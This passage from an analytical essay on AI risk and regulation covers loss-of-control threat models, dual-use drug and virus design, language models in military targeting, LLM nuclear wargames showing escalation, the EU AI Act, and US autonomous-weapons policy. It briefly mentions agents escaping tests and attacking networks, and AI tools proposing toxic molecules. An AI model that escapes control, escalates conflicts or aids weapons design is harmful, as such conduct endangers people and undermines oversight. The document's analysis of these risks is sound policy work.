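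Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise insist, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure to recover each need their own evidence. Showing that an agent can escape a test does not show that it could spread widely, or that people could not shut it down.

Experts disagree about how likely the severe outcomes are. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch it in time. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not enough to allow loss of control. Their assessment came five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it may understate what agents can now do over a network, though an agent that can break into a company is still far from impossible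 to stop.

Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic about the long run. They expect competition to keep pushing companies and governments to give AI systems more access in more important settings. Once enough systems have enough access, a harmful goal or a malfunction could set off a loss of control, and they think society is highly likely to face such a threat eventually. The pressure is real, because an agent that has to ask permission for everything saves little time. But they don't say when the threat would arise or estimate its probability. Their conclusion also depends on people continuing to grant access after seeing smaller accidents.

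### Narrow tools that could help cause mass harm

Even a narrow system can enable great harm if a person intends it. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described an experiment with a program that proposes molecules for new medicines. Their company normally steered it away from toxic molecules. For a conference talk on chemical and biological threats, they had it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons.

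The program could only propose molecules, and it took no action in the world. Judged by its autonomy and generality, it should have been among the safest systems in the table.

The experiment measured only the first step towards a chemical weapon, finding candidate molecules, and did not show that AI had made such weapons easy to obtain. The team did not make or test any of the molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction. An attacker would still need ingredients that governments control, suitable equipment and people who could work with deadly substances without killing themselves. Attackers may not lack ideas, either. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo chose a nerve agent that chemists had known for decades, and had great trouble producing it. The experiment was still a good warning to companies that had never thought of their software as dangerous.

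Later work with biological tools went further than the experiment with toxic molecules by testing the designs in a laboratory. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and the team had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The same method may not work for a human virus, which is a different and often more complicated problem.

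In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported a gap in the software that companies selling made-to-order DNA use to check orders for dangerous sequences. The software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The team worked with the software's makers on a repair before publishing, and the repaired software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of them would have been harmful.

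General models add a different danger because they can explain biological work to people who don't already know the field, whereas specialist design tools are most useful to people who do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that leading language models have outperformed PhD-level experts in tests of help with laboratory work on viruses, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. A good score on written questions doesn't show that a beginner could succeed in a laboratory, where much depends on practical skill. But a general agent that can also operate specialist tools would combine the two dangers, so assessing the chatbot and the design tool separately could underestimate what someone using both can do.

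### Language models in military targeting

Armies have mostly used narrow software to recognise targets, but the US military has also begun to use general-purpose models. *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first AI system on the US military's classified network. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes Claude as part of the Maven targeting system and says American forces reportedly used it during strikes on Iran.

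These reports don't establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike. Searching documents for an analyst would be very different from recommending a building to attack. A language model can also fail in ways that an image detector can't. If its sources include an outdated record, it might repeat it in a fluent summary without the date. An officer may find that error harder to notice than a box drawn around the wrong vehicle.

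In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set the limits on such uses. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of US citizens. When talks broke down in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that had typically applied to companies such as Huawei with ties to foreign adversaries. The decision ended a contract worth up to $200 million, according to AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI offered its own technology instead.

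The two sides also disagreed about what the designation prohibited. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law bars contractors only from using Claude directly in their military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers came to a similar conclusion. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was considering its next step. The label stands for now, but the ruling doesn't settle whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets.

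The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not insert itself into the chain of command. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, argued that building a company's policy preferences into a model could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons. A model that unexpectedly refused a request during an operation could put lives at risk, and voters can't remove a company's managers. But a lawful use can still be more than a model can do safely, and the developer may know better than the customer where the model fails, just as an aircraft maker knows the speeds at which a wing may break.

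Whoever is right, a supplier's refusal gives limited protection, because the Pentagon can turn to another company and autonomous weapons can be built without a language model.

War may also make people less willing to keep such limits. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that armies short of time and staff may deploy poorly tested systems and let them replace people in intelligence and decision-making. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis, and note that commanders have reasons to prefer predictable weapons.

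### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have used wargames to test how language models might behave as advisers or leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early set in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, eight copies of a model each led an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them most readily.

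In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games.

| Outcome | Share of games |
|---|---|
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield | 95% |
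| At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at an enemy's homeland | 76% |
| Either side chose to make a concession or surrender | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it faced defeat by a certain turn.

Twenty-one games is a small sample, and even if we treat them as independent, 95% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 77% to 99%. A larger problem is that nobody knows how the rate relates to a real crisis. The models had been trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises escalate, the rules gave them a series of increasingly severe nuclear options, and no one could die. Payne's games also had no human players to compare with the models.

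In an earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparter and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to language models that simulated teams of such experts. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their choices. The broad agreement makes it less likely that the models escalate only because of a peculiarity of machines. The effect of scenario changes suggests that a model that gave cautious advice in one exercise might give different advice in the next.

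No government is known to let a language model decide whether to launch a nuclear strike, so these games are mainly relevant to the advice a model might give. A military could start using such advice without buying or approving a new system, because an officer who uses a language model to summarise reports of troop movements can also ask it how to respond.

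## Do laws sort AI by what it can do or by where it is used?

Most rules now in force sort AI by use. The European Union's AI Act does so for most systems, but it also has a separate class for the most capable general-purpose models. A law that sorts by use would treat an office chatbot differently once a military officer started asking it how to respond to troop movements, but a law that sorts by capability would not, because the software is the same.

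### How the AI Act treats four systems

The AI Act bans a few practices and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems and few on most others. *Article 6*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

The first route is for products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. It applies to an AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before sale. The second route covers uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use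 this exemption, and a company that claims it must document its reasons and register the system.

How many things a system can do has almost no effect on how laws classify it. A program that only scores job applicants is as narrow as a chess engine, but it is high-risk because of how employers use the scores.

| System | Test | Class | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer opponent in a video game | Neither route applies | Not high-risk | Very few |
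| Shop's product recommender | Neither route applies | Not high-risk | Very few |
| Program that closes a gas valve when the pressure is too high | Safety component in the supply of gas (Annex III) | High-risk | Manage risks, check training data, keep logs, allow human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and security, report serious incidents |
| One of the most advanced general-purpose models | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data, notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |

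The shop's recommender profiles its customers, but profiling matters only for systems already on the list. A chess engine is also outside the high-risk class, although a robot arm that plays chess with children could come under the safety rules for toys or machinery.

The class depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the European Commission explains as the use that the provider, usually the developer, describes in its information and documentation. A developer can therefore find out its duties before selling anything, but the same software can be in different classes if two companies describe it differently.

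### What counts as a safety component

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because lawmakers thought the old definition of a safety component might be too broad. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not gain a safety function merely by being part of a regulated product. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, adds that such software is excluded only if its failure creates no health or safety risk.

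A model that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks seems to meet the second half of the definition, because a wrong dose could poison people, even if its owner bought it to save chemicals. However, an older passage in the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A monitor that checks the water pressure clearly fits that description, but a dosing controller may not, because the works cannot run without one. The owner could therefore argue that the controller, the more dangerous of the two systems, is not high-risk. The definition should carry more weight than the preamble, but regulators or courts may have to settle the point.

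### How the Act measures capability

For general-purpose models, the Act uses training computation as a stand-in for capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, and can also designate a model that falls below it.

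A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion word fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it, though the two models would probably have similar abilities.

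Computation is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far, and puts the cost of training one in the tens of millions. The measure becomes less accurate as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation. It also doesn't account for the tools a customer will connect to the model.

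The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out duties that have applied to all providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act's preamble, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, gives major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as examples. These duties partly address the concern of Shevlane and colleagues, who criticised an early draft of the Act for rating systems only by the domain in which they work.

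### When the high-risk rules begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties begin |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as safety components of water, gas or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

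If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly, so the company has a reason to leave the design alone even when it could be made safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* on the legal blog datalawgy.

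The amendments also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Ordinary product-safety law continues to apply in the meantime.

### Why weapons and social media are mostly elsewhere

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and because lawmakers considered international law the better framework for military AI. If a company sells the same recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police version. The Act classes a program that shortlists job applicants as high-risk, but it assigns no risk class to a military drone that chooses whom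 to kill.

Large social-media recommenders come mainly under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. It places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, these platforms must assess whether their services, including their recommenders, contribute to *systemic risks* such as harm to elections, public health or children. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer users at least one feed that does not rely on profiling.

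In 2023 the European Parliament voted to put the recommender systems of very large social-media platforms on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the final law left them out. The July 2026 amendments make the Digital Services Act's assessments and audits the starting point for judging AI built into very large platforms. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act on those platforms.

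The Digital Services Act sorts AI in a third way, by scale. A small shop has almost no duties under either law for its recommender, but the same program on a marketplace with 50 million European users would fall under the Act's strictest rules. Sorting by scale suits a harm that is slight for each user but may be serious across many.

### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The U.S. rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). This is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects its own targets once activated. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

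The difference between the two depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A drone instructed to find any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model. The Zaporizhzhia drone was also autonomous if its software picked from a list of object types.

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each attack, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the earlier version of the directive did not require this either. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate. The vagueness has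 a practical purpose, since a gun that shoots down missiles over open water needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But it also leaves the department to judge whether it has met its own standard.

The testing rules address several problems that make AI weapons unreliable. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. After it enters service, the military must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. However, the directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate. It asks for "sufficient confidence" and states that minimising failures does not mean never attacking.

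Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the weapon enters service. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. There are some exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or other vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles;
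- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense for Phalanx, but it would probably also cover a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles, and Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system, so a program that only suggests targets to an analyst may fall outside it, even if the analyst accepts nearly every suggestion.

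### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for reliable and controllable systems. It doesn't specify how the rules on autonomous weapons should change. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), thought the memorandum could signal a major change.

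No new text seems to have become public by early December. Hindustan Times still quoted the 2023 definition in October. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it, as it did with another document that spring.

That document was the military's targeting doctrine, which it revised in April without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and that in future there will be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

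The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This response could be consistent with the doctrine, because the Pentagon was describing the present and the doctrine partly describes the future. The doctrine does not by itself approve any weapon, and an autonomous weapon would still need the directive's reviews. But a supervisor who only monitors has a harder job than one who initiates each attack, especially if AI also speeds up operations, as predicted in the doctrine.

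The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. These principles come from a memo separate from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers don't prove that anyone broke the directive. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, which is a poor sign for a policy that relies on internal checks.

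The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare and wants it partly operational by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### What governments agreed in Geneva

An American directive does not bind Russia, and an army that limits its own weapons may worry that its enemies will not limit theirs. A treaty could deal with both problems. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

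Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Mother Jones, nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed.

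The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. The rules would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and allow other uses only against military objectives. The Committee defines an autonomous weapon much as the United States does, but stresses that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

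CNA attributes Russian and US opposition to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. In earlier rounds of the talks, both countries also argued that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks likely to do them excessive harm, whatever technology the attacker uses. States that prefer existing law add that new restrictions could outlaw weapons whose greater accuracy would spare civilians. Trump's June memorandum similarly predicts that AI will allow precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

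The legal argument is correct but incomplete. Sending a drone to kill civilians is a crime whether or not a pilot steers it. But before an attack, a commander has to judge whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive, which is very hard without knowing where the weapon will strike or who will be nearby. A commander can reduce the uncertainty by limiting the weapon to a small area, a short time and a type of target that civilians rarely resemble. Existing law doesn't specify how tight those limits must be, but a treaty could.

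Checking whether countries obeyed would be difficult. A banned drone may differ from a permitted one only in its software, so inspectors would probably have to recover the evidence from wreckage after an attack, as Hindustan Times notes. This is a good reason to expect less of a treaty, but not enough reason to reject one. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without a strong system of inspection, and armies have largely kept to the ban. But blinding lasers were much less useful to armies than drones that resist jamming, so compliance would probably be worse this time.

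### Three cases that are hard to classify

| Case | Rule most likely to apply | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a civilian image classifier into an attack drone | Directive 3000.09, if the US military does it | Before formal development and again before service | Other armies and armed groups |
| A company moves a general-purpose model into a control room | Duties for the model, then high-risk rules for the new use | Model duties since August 2025; high-risk duties from December 2027 | A gradual change of use that nobody reports |
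| A recommender does harm that shows up only across millions of users | Digital Services Act | At least once a year | Smaller platforms, and harm that is hard to measure |

Suppose a company sells an image classifier that car parks use to count lorries. The AI Act places very few obligations on the company, and it doesn't apply to an army that uses a copy only for war. Even if the compute threshold covered narrow models, this classifier would fall far below it. Training a standard image classifier takes about 25 billion operations per image, so 90 passes through 1.3 million images take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a three-millionth of the threshold.

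If the US military told the drone to attack any lorry it found, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon and normally need senior review. It would not need that review if an operator picked each lorry and the software only followed it. Another country might carry out its own legal review of the new weapon, but an armed group would ignore such rules. A court could judge the attack only afterwards. Export controls are unlikely to stop the copying. Among the main international arrangements, the Missile Technology Control Regime restricts delivery systems by payload and range, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and some civilian technology with military uses. Hindustan Times reports that neither covers the software that makes small drones autonomous.

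For example, an electricity company might buy a general-purpose model to write reports. If the model is advanced enough, its developer already has to assess systemic risks, but cannot know how each customer will connect it. The company's control-room engineers might then ask the model to explain alarms, and later let it disconnect power lines to prevent overloads. Once it can disconnect lines, it becomes a safety component, and the high-risk duties should apply from December 2027.

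The law firm Freshfields explains that a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the duties of a provider. The original seller may also have those duties. Freshfields notes that a system's intended purpose may include high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable from what it can do. The weak point is the middle stage, when operators act on the model's explanations of alarms. The company could call this user assistance, although a wrong explanation might lead to a blackout. CISA and its partners already advise against letting language models make safety decisions, but following that advice is voluntary.

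Suppose a feed's recommender system makes each user slightly more hostile to people with other political views. No single post breaks a rule, and the AI Act's high-risk class doesn't include the system. The Digital Services Act fits better because it requires very large platforms to look for risks to society as a whole, both every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

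However, the platform writes the first assessment of its own service. An auditor can check whether the company followed a sensible method, but even large experiments with feeds could have missed effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Approved researchers have a legal right to request data from these platforms, which should help them find smaller effects than they could with browser extensions. A platform with 40 million European users could run the same recommender without having to write an assessment or pay for an audit.
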